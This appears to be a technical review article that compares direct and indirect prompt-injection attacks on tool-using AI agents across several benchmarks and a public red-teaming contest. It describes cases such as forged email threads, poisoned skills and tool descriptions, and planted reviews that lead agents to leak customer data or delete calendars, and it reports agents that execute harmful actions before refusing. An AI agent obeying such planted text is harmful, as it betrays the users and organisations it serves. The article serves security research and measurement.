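# Direct and indirect red-teaming of tool-using AI agents: why the gap in attack success differs between models

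## The two routes of attack and the stages each must pass

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a payment, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Companies now connect agents to email accounts, customer records and source code, which makes the agents worth attacking. In red-teaming, developers and outside researchers attack agents under controlled conditions to find out where they fail.

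A direct attack arrives in the user's own message, usually because the user is the attacker. In an indirect attack, someone else plants hostile text in an email, web page, file or tool description that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job for an innocent user. Studies that have measured both routes disagree about which works better, and the gap varies in size between models and sometimes reverses. The confusion arises partly because researchers use "direct" and "indirect" for several different things, and partly because of the number of stages each kind of attack must pass.

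### What an agent does with text

The language model inside an agent, called the backbone model, produces only text. The agent framework, ordinary software around the model, does everything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers building on Claude models, describes how the two interact. The framework sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a mailbox search for messages since yesterday. The framework runs the search and sends back the original messages, the tool call and the output, called the tool result. The model uses all of this to generate its next response. The loop continues until the model stops producing tool calls, which may mean that it has finished, reached a length limit or refused.

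After a few rounds, the text in front of the model has many authors. The developer wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation. The user wrote a request, the tool suppliers wrote the tool descriptions, and strangers wrote the emails. The role attached to a piece of text does not always match who wrote it. In Claude's programming interface, tool results arrive in a message with the user's role, though in a block with its own label. Tool descriptions get a more privileged position. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's instructions, so a third party who writes a tool description gets text into the system prompt before the user has typed anything.

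All of this reaches the model as one stream. OpenAI publishes a library, Harmony, that turns system, developer and user messages into a single list of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Markers in the list show who is speaking, but according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the style of a passage drives which speaker the model internally attributes it to, even when the markers contradict the style.

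*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping agents, formally models an agent's next action as a function of its history, which contains the user's task x followed by alternating observations and actions. A direct attack replaces x with an altered x′. An indirect attack leaves x unchanged and alters the environment so that an observation contains the hostile text. In both cases, the attacker's text enters the same history, and the agent has no reliable way to treat one part of it as instruction and another as data.

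*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the similarity between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from ever interpreting input as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so programmers have no boundary between instructions and data to enforce. David C thinks it quite possible that the vulnerability will never be completely fixed. Developers do train models to rank instructions by their source (an "instruction hierarchy"), with varying success.

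### One theft, two routes

Suppose a company's agent can read the customer database and send email, and somebody wants the customer list sent to an outside address.

In the direct route, a salesman about to join a competitor asks the agent to export the list and email it to his private account. The agent certainly reads the request, which is clearly an instruction from the user. The theft can still fail if the model judges the request harmful and refuses it, or if it agrees but makes a mistake, such as exporting the wrong table or failing to attach the file.

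By the indirect route, an outsider sends the company an email containing a paragraph that tells the agent to send the customer list to his address. A different employee, who means no harm, asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. The agent searches the mailbox and gets back five messages, including the outsider's. This attack can fail at more points than the direct one. The agent may never open the message. It may open the message but treat the paragraph as part of what it has to summarise, perhaps remarking that the email contains an odd request. It may take the paragraph as an instruction but refuse to give away customer data. Or it may try to send the list and fail, as it might have done for the salesman.

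Researchers have tested attacks similar to this second theft. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal for agents to work in. In one of their attacks, a forged email thread implies that the user has already approved sharing some data. The agent infers consent, fetches confidential records from the customer database and emails them out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models with planted text. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email in the inbox gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline.

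The two routes also differ in who gets hurt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that a third party mounts an indirect attack and that the victim is often the model's own user. In a direct attack by a malicious user, the victims are others, in this case the company and its customers.

### What researchers have meant by "direct"

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022, before agents were common. Perez and Ribeiro published one of the early studies that year. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they attacked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker types text that makes an application drop its assigned task for another one. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the application to reveal its hidden system prompt. Both attacks came from the user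 and harmed the developer. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect scenario, in which the hostile text sits in outside material that the application retrieves. Dziemian and colleagues credit these two papers with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

Goal hijacking and prompt leaking don't have to involve harmful requests. An attacker who makes a spell-checker print a silly sentence instead of a correction has hijacked its goal without requesting anything the model was trained to refuse. Tests of agents mostly involve more harmful requests, and the word "direct" has come to cover three situations in these tests.

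One form of attack is a plain harmful request, in which the attacker openly states the goal. Current agents are good at refusing these requests. When Chen and colleagues gave agents malicious goals without embellishment, almost all of the agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero.

Direct attacks also include the disguised request, usually called a jailbreak, in which the user wants the same thing but words it to avoid refusal. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) separates jailbreaking, which passes off a malicious prompt as a benign one, from prompt injection, which passes off user input as a system-level instruction. Disguising the request makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker rework the requests, direct attacks succeeded in 26.9% to 59.6% of test cases, depending on the agent. Their rules also allow the malicious user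 to combine his message with planted material, so these figures don't measure the effect of the user's message alone.

In the remaining situation, the user is innocent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, define a direct injection as an attacker's instruction added to the end of a legitimate user's prompt. This could happen if the user buys prompts from a dishonest prompt-writing service, or if someone intercepts the message on its way to the agent. Their indirect injection adds the same kind of instruction to a tool's response instead, using the same five ways of attaching it. In both conditions the attacker also adds a tool to the agent's toolkit, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses that tool. This cleanly compares two positions in the text, but it gives little idea of how the agent would treat a user who openly asks for help with a theft. Wang and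 colleagues also define their direct attack as a modification of the user's input. They use it as a reference condition, deliberately giving the attacker stronger access than a real reviewer or seller would have.

An agent could thus have an attack success rate near zero on plain requests and a very high one when text is appended, and papers would report both rates as its vulnerability to direct attack.

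### What researchers have meant by "indirect"

Most work on indirect attacks concerns environment injection, where the hostile text sits in data that the agent retrieves, such as the email in the mailbox, a product review or a comment in a code repository. In tool injection, the text sits in the description of a tool, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. In skill injection, it sits in a skill, a reusable file of instructions that the agent loads for a certain kind of job. To steal the customer list this way, the outsider might publish a skill for preparing sales reports that includes a step to send him a copy of the data.

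Chen and colleagues found that injections into skills and tools succeeded more often than injections into the environment, and they suggest that agents treat environment data as more external. This fits how agents work, since skills are written to be followed and a tool description may be in the system prompt itself, whereas an agent has no obvious reason to obey an email from a stranger.

Misleading content needs separate treatment because it contains no instruction, so an agent that ignored every planted command would still be vulnerable to it. Suppose the outsider's email only announces, falsely, that the company's auditors have a new address. A week later an employee asks the agent to send the customer list to the auditors, and the agent looks up the address and sends the list to the attacker, having followed only its user's instructions. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines prompt injection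 as an attempt to redirect a system through an instruction that the attacker wrote, which excludes this case. Chen and colleagues' forged approval thread is a borderline case, since it relies heavily on supplying a false fact (that the user has agreed) and letting the agent draw the conclusion.

### Attack success rate and the gap

Researchers summarise a test with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The choice of denominator can change the rate considerably. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants made 271,588 attempts and achieved 8,648 successes, for an ASR of 3.2%. But they could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, and the same successes amount to 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions. Chen and colleagues replay a fixed set of attacks against every agent and report the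 share of test cases in which the agent fully carried out the malicious goal.

Studies also define success differently. Wang and colleagues require an executed action, so an agent that only says it will leak an address does not count as a success. *ASPI* (2026), a study of agents that ask clarifying questions, counts both partial and full compliance with the planted instruction as success. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for web agents, scores a run as only partial if the agent took up the attacker's objective but did not complete it.

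The gap is direct ASR minus indirect ASR, in percentage points. If direct attacks on an agent succeed 50% of the time and indirect attacks 30%, its gap is +20 points. A negative gap means indirect attacks succeed more often. The gap is meaningful only if both rates use the same denominator and the same test of success. It does not measure overall safety, since an agent has a gap of zero whether 60% of attacks succeed by each route or none do.

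### The stages as a formula

An attack has to survive every stage, so its success rate is a product:

**Direct ASR = P(not refused) × P(completed)**

**Indirect ASR = P(injected text seen) × P(taken as an instruction) × P(not refused) × P(completed)**

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. In the indirect line, for example, P(not refused) is the share of cases without a refusal among those where the agent has seen the text and taken it as an instruction. With the factors defined this way, the product is exact by the chain rule of probability. It is no longer exact if the refusal rate comes from one study and the completion rate from another, because the cases that reach each stage will differ between the studies.

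The expression for direct attacks has fewer factors because an agent always reads its user's message and has every reason to treat it as an instruction. The second assumption is less reliable when hostile text is added to the end of an innocent user's prompt. The agent will see the text but may notice that it does not belong there, so the expression should again include the factor for whether the agent takes the text as an instruction.

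Existing studies record some of these stages. Chen and colleagues' automated attacker diagnoses why an attack failed. It tries another channel, such as a tool description, if the agent never observed the planted email, and a better disguise if the agent rejected the text outright. *MUZZLE* separates runs in which the agent ignored the planted objective from those in which it adopted the objective but got stuck. *On Task, Off Track* logs attempted tool calls separately from completed actions.

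The difference between "not taken as an instruction" and "refused" is the hardest to observe. *ASPI* has one label for an agent that explicitly recognises the planted instruction and declines it, and another for an agent that continues the user's task without engaging with the instruction. In the second case, the model may have treated the text as data, or it may have recognised an attack and not mentioned it.

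An agent can also refuse too late. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built on two frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, execute a harmful tool call and refuse only afterwards, when a customer list, for example, had already been sent out. Their scoring inspects the final state of the simulated services, so the attack still counts as successful. "Not refused" in the formula therefore has to mean "not refused before the harm was done".

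Here is an example with invented numbers. Neither model exists.

| | Seen | Taken as an instruction | Not refused | Completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, direct | – | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72% |
| Model A, indirect | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 15% |
| Model B, direct | – | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Model B, indirect | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | about 34% |

Model A complies with most of its user's requests, including harmful ones, and seldom treats text in an email as an instruction, so its gap is +57 points. Model B is more likely to refuse its user's harmful requests but often mistakes text from other sources for its user's instructions, and its gap is −16 points. Both models are equally able to complete the action once they start, so ability does not explain why the gaps have opposite signs.

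When completion is equally likely by both routes, as it is here, it comes out as a common factor:

**Gap = P(completed) × [P(not refused, direct) − P(seen) × P(taken as an instruction) × P(not refused, indirect)]**

For Model A the bracket is 0.8 − 0.162, and for Model B it is 0.2 − 0.378. The indirect term is multiplied by the probabilities that the model sees the planted text and takes it as an instruction, which can only reduce it. So with equal completion, the gap can be negative only if the model refuses planted instructions, once it has taken them as instructions, less often than it refuses the user's requests. Model B refuses 30% of such planted instructions and 80% of the user's requests. A real model might behave like this because a planted instruction can look like a routine step in the user's work, whereas a user's request for a stolen customer list is not part of any innocent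 task.

A model's ability to complete the action affects the size of the gap. If both models completed it only 45% of the time, Model A's gap would shrink to +29 points and Model B's to −8, even though neither would be any better at recognising an attack. Completion rates can also differ between the two routes. The salesman can tell the agent which table to export and correct it when it goes wrong, while the outsider has to guess at the company's tools in advance and can't send a second message.

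## Four studies that measured both routes

Four large studies tested the same models with both direct and indirect attacks and published a success rate for each route. In three of them, direct attacks succeeded more often against nearly every model, by margins of 2 to 83 percentage points. In the fourth, a public contest held in spring 2025, indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. A smaller study adds six more models, and two benchmarks from 2026 give partial evidence.

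### How the researchers built and scored the attacks

DTap, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, covers the widest range of work. Its simulated services span 14 domains, including travel, finance, medicine and software development. It contains 1,998 indirect and 1,878 direct attack tasks, plus 2,806 tasks that measure whether an agent can do its job when nobody attacks it. Seventeen red-teaming specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months.

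Each attack task began with a malicious goal taken from a company's usage policy, a regulation or a known kind of misuse. The team's automated attacker then had up to ten rounds to make a stand-in agent, running GPT-5.1, carry out the goal. The team reviewed the attacks that worked, kept a balanced selection and replayed them against eight other combinations of model and framework. These were transferred attacks, replayed without being adapted to the new agents. Success depended on the final state of the simulated services. The overall rates appear to be plain averages of the 14 domain rates, so each domain counts equally regardless of how many tasks it has.

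Wang and colleagues tested two web agents on StakeBench (June 2026), a benchmark limited to online shopping. NanoBrowser is a browser extension with separate modules for planning and navigation, and BrowserUse is a single agent that works in a loop. Each ran on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks covered 12 kinds of harm to the shopper, the sellers or the shop, such as inducing a purchase, disclosing personal details or cancelling an order. Indirect attackers could write only where a real reviewer or seller could, in reviews, ratings and product details. Direct attackers could alter the shopper's instruction.

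The StakeBench attacks come from 9 direct and 13 indirect templates. The team developed these on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 to avoid tuning them to the models being tested. They then filled in each template with products from 12 categories, which gave 108 direct and 156 indirect cases. They ran every case three times on each of the four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded, based on the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. Human annotators checked half of the runs and agreed with about 91% of GPT-5's verdicts on success.

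*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025, for prizes worth $171,800. Gray Swan AI, which runs an online red-teaming arena, organised the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it alongside several AI companies. Participants learned quickly whether an attack had worked and could revise it, so these attacks were adaptive, unlike the replayed ones in DTap.

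The contest had 44 scenarios. In one direct scenario, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and its system prompt forbids it to show a patient anyone else's. The participant plays a patient and tries to talk the agent into doing so. In an indirect scenario, a calendar assistant has searched for nearby sporting events at a user's request. The participant writes the description of one of the results, trying to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025. Programs or panels of three language models judged the submissions, and participants could appeal, ultimately to a human. Some dubious wins were still accepted, including one where the participant had to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and got it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

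Zhang and colleagues ran the oldest of the four studies in 2024, on 13 models that developers have since replaced. As described above, they compared the same kinds of instruction in two positions. The agents had ten jobs, such as system administration and investment, and the researchers supplied 400 attack tools for purposes such as wiping data. They measured attack success as the share of attacked tasks in which the agent used the attacker's tool.

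Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, made a similar comparison on teams of agents that pass messages to one another. They appended a harmful instruction to the user's request (the direct test) or put a similar one in the output of a corrupted tool (the indirect test). They used fixed rules to check whether any agent had taken the harmful action, and the results matched human judgement in 98 of 100 sampled runs. The direct test covers five environments, but the indirect test covers only four, because agents in the fifth just debate and have no tools. The published overall rates are therefore not quite comparable, so the table below averages the direct rates over the four shared environments.

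### The gaps

Rates are percentages and gaps are in percentage points. Chen and colleagues' rates are shares of test cases, Wang and colleagues' are shares of runs, and the contest's are shares of user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. A difference of a few points between rows from different studies therefore means very little.

| Study | Agent, model or type of attack | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR | Gap |
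|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5 | 28.5 | +18.0 |
| | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 41.7 | +17.9 |
| | OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.7 | +12.1 |
| | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 28.9 | 17.7 | +11.2 |
| | OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 51.0 | 40.0 | +11.0 |
| | OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 38.6 | 35.6 | +3.0 |
| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 | 25.2 | +1.7 |
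| | Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 47.9 | 55.7 | −7.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 92.3 | 53.0 | +39.3 |
| | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 79.0 | 41.7 | +37.3 |
| | BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9 | 53.9 | +23.0 |
| | NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 68.6 | +17.2 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models, all attacks | 5.7 | 27.1 | −21.4 |
| | Prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | −11.1 |
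| | Confidentiality breaches | 7.8 | 29.8 | −22.0 |
| | Prohibited actions | 4.2 | 36.8 | −32.6 |
| | Conflicting objectives | 7.0 | not tested | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average of 13 models | 72.7 | 27.6 | +45.1 |
| | Gemma2-27B | 96.8 | 14.2 | +82.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 85.7 | 12.1 | +73.6 |
| | Qwen2-72B | 87.0 | 21.4 | +65.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 44.6 | +50.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.4 | 55.1 | +43.3 |
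| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 59.7 | +31.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 60.4 | 62.5 | −2.1 |
| Nöther and colleagues | Llama 70B | 67.7 | 30.9 | +36.8 |
| | Llama 8B | 48.3 | 27.5 | +20.8 |
| | Mistral Nemo | 58.3 | 37.7 | +20.6 |
| | Command R | 30.8 | 14.0 | +16.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 64.4 | 59.4 | +5.0 |
| | Qwen3 | 40.5 | 37.6 | +2.9 |

### DTap: mostly moderate gaps, and one reversal

Seven of the eight DTap agents have a positive gap, but two of those gaps are very small. With about 1,900 tasks for each route, chance could move a gap by roughly three points either way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore shows no measurable difference between the routes, and the +3.0 for GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, a computer-use agent, is borderline. The −7.8 for Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be sampling noise.

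The indirect rate pools injections into data, tools and skills, and the averages hide large differences between domains.

The paper's commentary is less reliable than its table of results. Chen and colleagues write that agents on OpenAI's Agents SDK, Claude Code and OpenClaw resist indirect attacks better than direct ones, "with over a 20% gap". The largest gap in the overall results is 18.0 percentage points. Perhaps they meant a relative difference. For example, GPT-5.4's direct rate of 51.0% is 27.5% higher than its indirect rate of 40.0%. But the direct rate is only about 7% higher than the indirect rate for Claude Code and about 8% higher for OpenClaw with GPT-5.2, so the statement is wrong for these two on either reading.

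The commentary also calls Claude Code the most robust capable agent against both direct and indirect attacks. Claude Code has the lowest direct attack success rate, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has a lower indirect rate (17.7% versus 25.2%) and completes more of the ordinary tasks (86.3% versus 80.8%). One passage mentions six configurations, but the results list eight, so the team may have added some after writing the analysis.

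These two agents also show that the gap does not measure safety. Direct attacks succeed about equally often against both, at 26.9% for Claude Code and 28.9% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. OpenClaw has the wider gap almost entirely because it resists indirect attacks better. Someone who picked the agent with the smaller gap would get Claude Code, which is easier to attack through planted text.

Quite different agents can also have similar gaps. The gap is +18.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and +17.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet DeepSeek's agent completes 83.3% of ordinary tasks and GPT-OSS-120B's only 36.2%. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's agent often goes along with an attack but fails to finish it. If such failures lower the success rates of both routes by the same proportion, a more competent agent that was just as willing to go along with attacks would have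 a gap wider than 18 points.

The gap also depends on the framework. Under the same attacks, GPT-5.2 has a gap of +12.1 in OpenAI's framework and +3.0 in OpenClaw.

### StakeBench: wide gaps in a small shop

StakeBench produced wider gaps than DTap for all but one of its agents. The lowest direct success rate in the study, 76.85%, is higher than the highest indirect rate, 68.59%, so direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones no matter which of the tested agents and models are compared. However, Wang and colleagues include the direct condition only for reference.

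Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash narrowed the gap by 20.1 points in NanoBrowser (from +37.3 to +17.2) and 16.3 points in BrowserUse (from +39.3 to +23.0), but for different reasons. In NanoBrowser, the indirect rate rose by 26.9 points and the direct rate by only 6.8, so the gap narrowed because planted reviews became much more effective. In BrowserUse, the indirect rate rose by less than a point while the direct rate fell by 15.4. A shop owner worried about malicious reviews would care a lot about the change in NanoBrowser and hardly at all about the one in BrowserUse.

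For indirect attacks, the researchers also recorded whether the agent still did what the shopper had asked. Attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded in about half of the runs but seriously disrupted the shopping task in fewer than a fifth, so many victims would receive what they ordered and have no reason to suspect an attack. Attacks on sellers succeeded somewhat more often, in 57% to 60% of runs, and were about twice as likely to disrupt the task. The direct attacks have no such measure because they rewrite the instruction, which leaves no legitimate task to compare with.

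These results are less precise than the number of runs suggests. Each direct rate comes from 324 runs of 9 attack templates, and each indirect rate from 468 runs of 13, with the templates repeated for different products. Testing more products gives a more precise rate for each template but doesn't show how well a newly written attack would work. The gaps are wide enough that their direction would probably hold with other templates, at least for this shop and these agents, but their sizes could easily change.

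### The contest: indirect attacks win

In the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The mix of scenarios alone does not explain this gap, because indirect attacks also succeeded more often within each of the three categories tested by both routes. The gap was widest for prohibited actions such as deleting a calendar, at 32.6 percentage points, and narrowest for prohibited content, at 11.1. The organisers tested the fourth category, "conflicting objectives", only by the direct route, with scenarios such as persuading a sales agent to knowingly charge more for insulin than the law allows.

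However, the categories are broad, and two scenarios in the same category can have very different goals. One indirect scenario, in which a job applicant plants text in a CV to get a high score from a hiring agent, counts as prohibited content although its aim is fairly mild. The direct scenarios do not include the same attack typed by the user. The contest therefore shows that participants did better in the indirect scenarios they were given, but it does not show that the same goal is easier to reach through planted text.

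The published breakdown by route also pools all 22 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their overall attack success rates varied widely. The average gap of −21.4 could arise if every model had a negative gap, or if a minority had very large negative gaps and the rest had none. The pooled result doesn't show which happened, and the models date from early 2025.

The success rate here also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per session. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, compared with 12.7% of sessions. If participants typically made more attempts per session by one route than by the other, the gap between routes would be different per attempt than per session.

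The gap of −21.4 describes an average session, and it may hardly exist for an attacker who can keep trying. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, most of the models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. The scenarios include both routes, so both success rates must be close to 100% by that point.

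### Older models: the widest gaps

In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study, the average gap is +45.1 points, and 12 of the 13 models have a positive gap. Gemma2-27B, an open model from Google, has the largest gap. It used the attacker's tool in 96.8% of tasks when the instruction came at the end of the user's prompt and in 14.2% when it came in a tool's response. The study used the same kinds of instructions in both positions, so it isolates the effect of the route much better than the contest, which used different scenarios for the two routes.

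Most of these models were poor agents, though. On average they completed 29% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack, and Mixtral-8x7B completed none. Gemma2-27B completed 31.5%, even though it almost always called the attacker's tool when the user's prompt told it to. To pass an ordinary task, an agent had to use every tool the task required, whereas the appended instruction named the tool to call. A high direct rate in this study therefore shows that a model follows a plain order to call a named tool, but not that it could have carried out a theft with several steps.

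GPT-4o is the exception, with a gap of −2.1. That alone would hardly count as a reversal, but when the researchers ran both kinds of attack again as a baseline for testing defences, GPT-4o's direct rate (55.5%) was also lower than its indirect rate (62.0%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly as high an indirect rate as GPT-4o but a direct rate of 90.8%, which gives it a gap of +31.1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the two most capable agents in the study, completing 79% and 100% of the ordinary tasks respectively, so capability alone did not determine the sign of the gap even in 2024.

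Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones on all six models that Nöther and colleagues tested, by 2.9 to 36.8 percentage points. The gap was wider for the larger of the two Llama models, which was much more vulnerable than the smaller one to instructions in the user's request (67.7% against 48.3%) but only slightly more vulnerable to corrupted tools (30.9% against 27.5%).

At the other end of the range, Qwen3's gap of +2.9 is an average of very different results. When the team of agents worked as a personal assistant, direct attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time and indirect attacks 73.5%, a gap of −26.6. When the team wrote software, the rates were 24.2% and 3.8%, a gap of +20.4. The small average is therefore misleading, because the route made a large difference in both settings but in opposite directions.

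### Two further benchmarks from 2026

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 496 tasks, including 181 indirect attacks and 46 direct ones. The direct tasks come from an openly malicious user. About 39% of them are undisguised requests, and another 37% give a false justification such as an emergency. With only 46 direct tasks, each one changes a model's direct attack success rate by more than two percentage points, so the gap between direct and indirect success would be a rough figure for any single model.

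Li and colleagues score whether the agent avoided harm separately from whether it recognised the attack, which makes their scoring more informative than that of the other benchmarks. They found that agents often avoided harm without recognising the attack, so a low success rate for indirect attacks is weak evidence that an agent can recognise them.

*ANGLER* (October 2026), a benchmark for web agents, tested the newest models in this comparison. "Direct prompt injection" succeeded 32.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5. For four types of attack placed in the web environment, such as pop-ups, the benchmark also measures engagement, which is how often the agent interacts with the planted content at all. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with the planted content at most 5.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%.

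An agent may click on a pop-up and then return to its task, so engagement rates can overstate attack success. Across the models in *ANGLER*, agents engaged with pop-ups 52.4% of the time, but the pop-ups achieved the attacker's goal only 17.1% of the time. The engagement rates still set a ceiling on success, because an agent can hardly carry out an attack in content it never touches. If the direct injections arrived in the user's own message, the gap would be at least +27 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and +31 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If they were plain instructions on a web page, the figures would compare two kinds of indirect injection and would not measure the gap between direct and indirect attacks.

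On the same benchmark, the older GPT-4o engaged with pop-ups 83.3% of the time and with distracting content 89.3% of the time, and these attacks succeeded in 42.3% and 39.3% of cases, respectively. The two newer models are much better at ignoring such content, but direct injection still works on them about a third of the time.

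## How the design of a test can create or reverse the gap

Gemini 3 Pro is the only agent in DTap with a clearly negative gap, and the size of that gap depends on whether the direct attacker disguises his request. On DTap's office tasks, the gap is −11.5 points if he disguises it and −65.9 if he states it openly. The planted text is the same in both comparisons. Researchers make several choices like this before running any agent, and some can change the sign of the gap.

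### Plain requests, optimised requests and the stand-in agent

Plain requests almost never succeeded in Chen and colleagues' tests, and none succeeded in the workflow domain, which covers email, calendars, shared documents and payments. The table compares these results with the success rates for requests that the team's automated attacker had reworked, and shows the resulting gaps.

| Agent | Direct, plain | Direct, optimised | Indirect, optimised | Gap, plain requests | Gap, optimised requests |
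|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 63.1 | −63.1 | +6.0 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 50.8 | −50.8 | +6.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 61.7 | 7.2 | −7.2 | +54.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 44.7 | 35.8 | −35.8 | +8.9 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 26.1 | −26.1 | +4.8 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 | 54.4 | 65.9 | −65.9 | −11.5 |

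All six agents have a negative gap when the requests are plain, but only Gemini does when they are optimised. The comparison with plain requests is unfair because the attacker had up to ten rounds to improve the planted text and none to improve the request. It is easy to make this comparison by accident, for example by taking an agent's direct rate from a test of refusals and its indirect rate from a test of injections.

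The limit of ten rounds is arbitrary. In the customer-relations domain, the automated attacker's first version broke the stand-in agent about 37% of the time. The success rate rose to over 85% after three rounds and nearly 100% after ten. Fraud and impersonation needed up to 6.3 rounds on average by the indirect route, while data theft needed as few as 1.8. With a lower limit, the attacker would still have achieved the easy goals but failed at many of the hard ones.

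Because the team kept only attacks that had worked on the stand-in (GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework), the published rate for any other agent is a conditional probability:

**Measured ASR = P(works on the tested agent | worked on the stand-in)**

An agent that shares the stand-in's weaknesses will look worse than an equally weak agent with different weaknesses. Related models tend to share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 contest, attacks transferred readily between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In DTap, the agents most closely related to the stand-in are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's framework, so their high attack success rates may partly reflect weaknesses they share with it.

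GPT-5.2's direct attack success rate is 20.2 points lower in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's framework, and its indirect rate is 11.1 points lower. Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw's design, but the drop could also have occurred because the attacks were used outside the framework they were built to beat. Replaying a fixed set of attacks cannot separate these explanations, though adding a second set developed on an OpenClaw agent could.

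Fixed attacks work much less often on models other than the one they first succeeded against. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, then replayed 62 successful attack sequences word for word. The replays worked in 67.2% of trials on the original target and 11.8% on other models. Sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

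If GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are related in the same way, DTap's choice of stand-in would make Gemini look especially weak. This is a guess based on a different pair of models, and it would explain high success rates for both direct and indirect attacks more easily than a negative gap. Selection distorts the gap only if the two kinds of attack transfer differently. They might, because planted text has to fit the way a particular framework presents its tools and their results.

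### The same text by both routes

Each of DTap's 3,876 attack tasks has its own malicious goal, so the direct and indirect success rates are measured on different harms. If the indirect goals were milder or easier to complete, the gap would shrink or turn negative for reasons unrelated to the attack route.

A paired design removes this problem. Suppose a tester writes one paragraph asking for the company's customer list to go to an outside address. In one run the paragraph is part of the user's message, and in the other it is in an email that the agent retrieves. The user's task and the tools stay the same, and the same program checks whether the list left the company. Over many such pairs, the cases with the same outcome by both routes cancel out:

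**Gap = (cases that succeed only directly − cases that succeed only indirectly) ÷ all cases**

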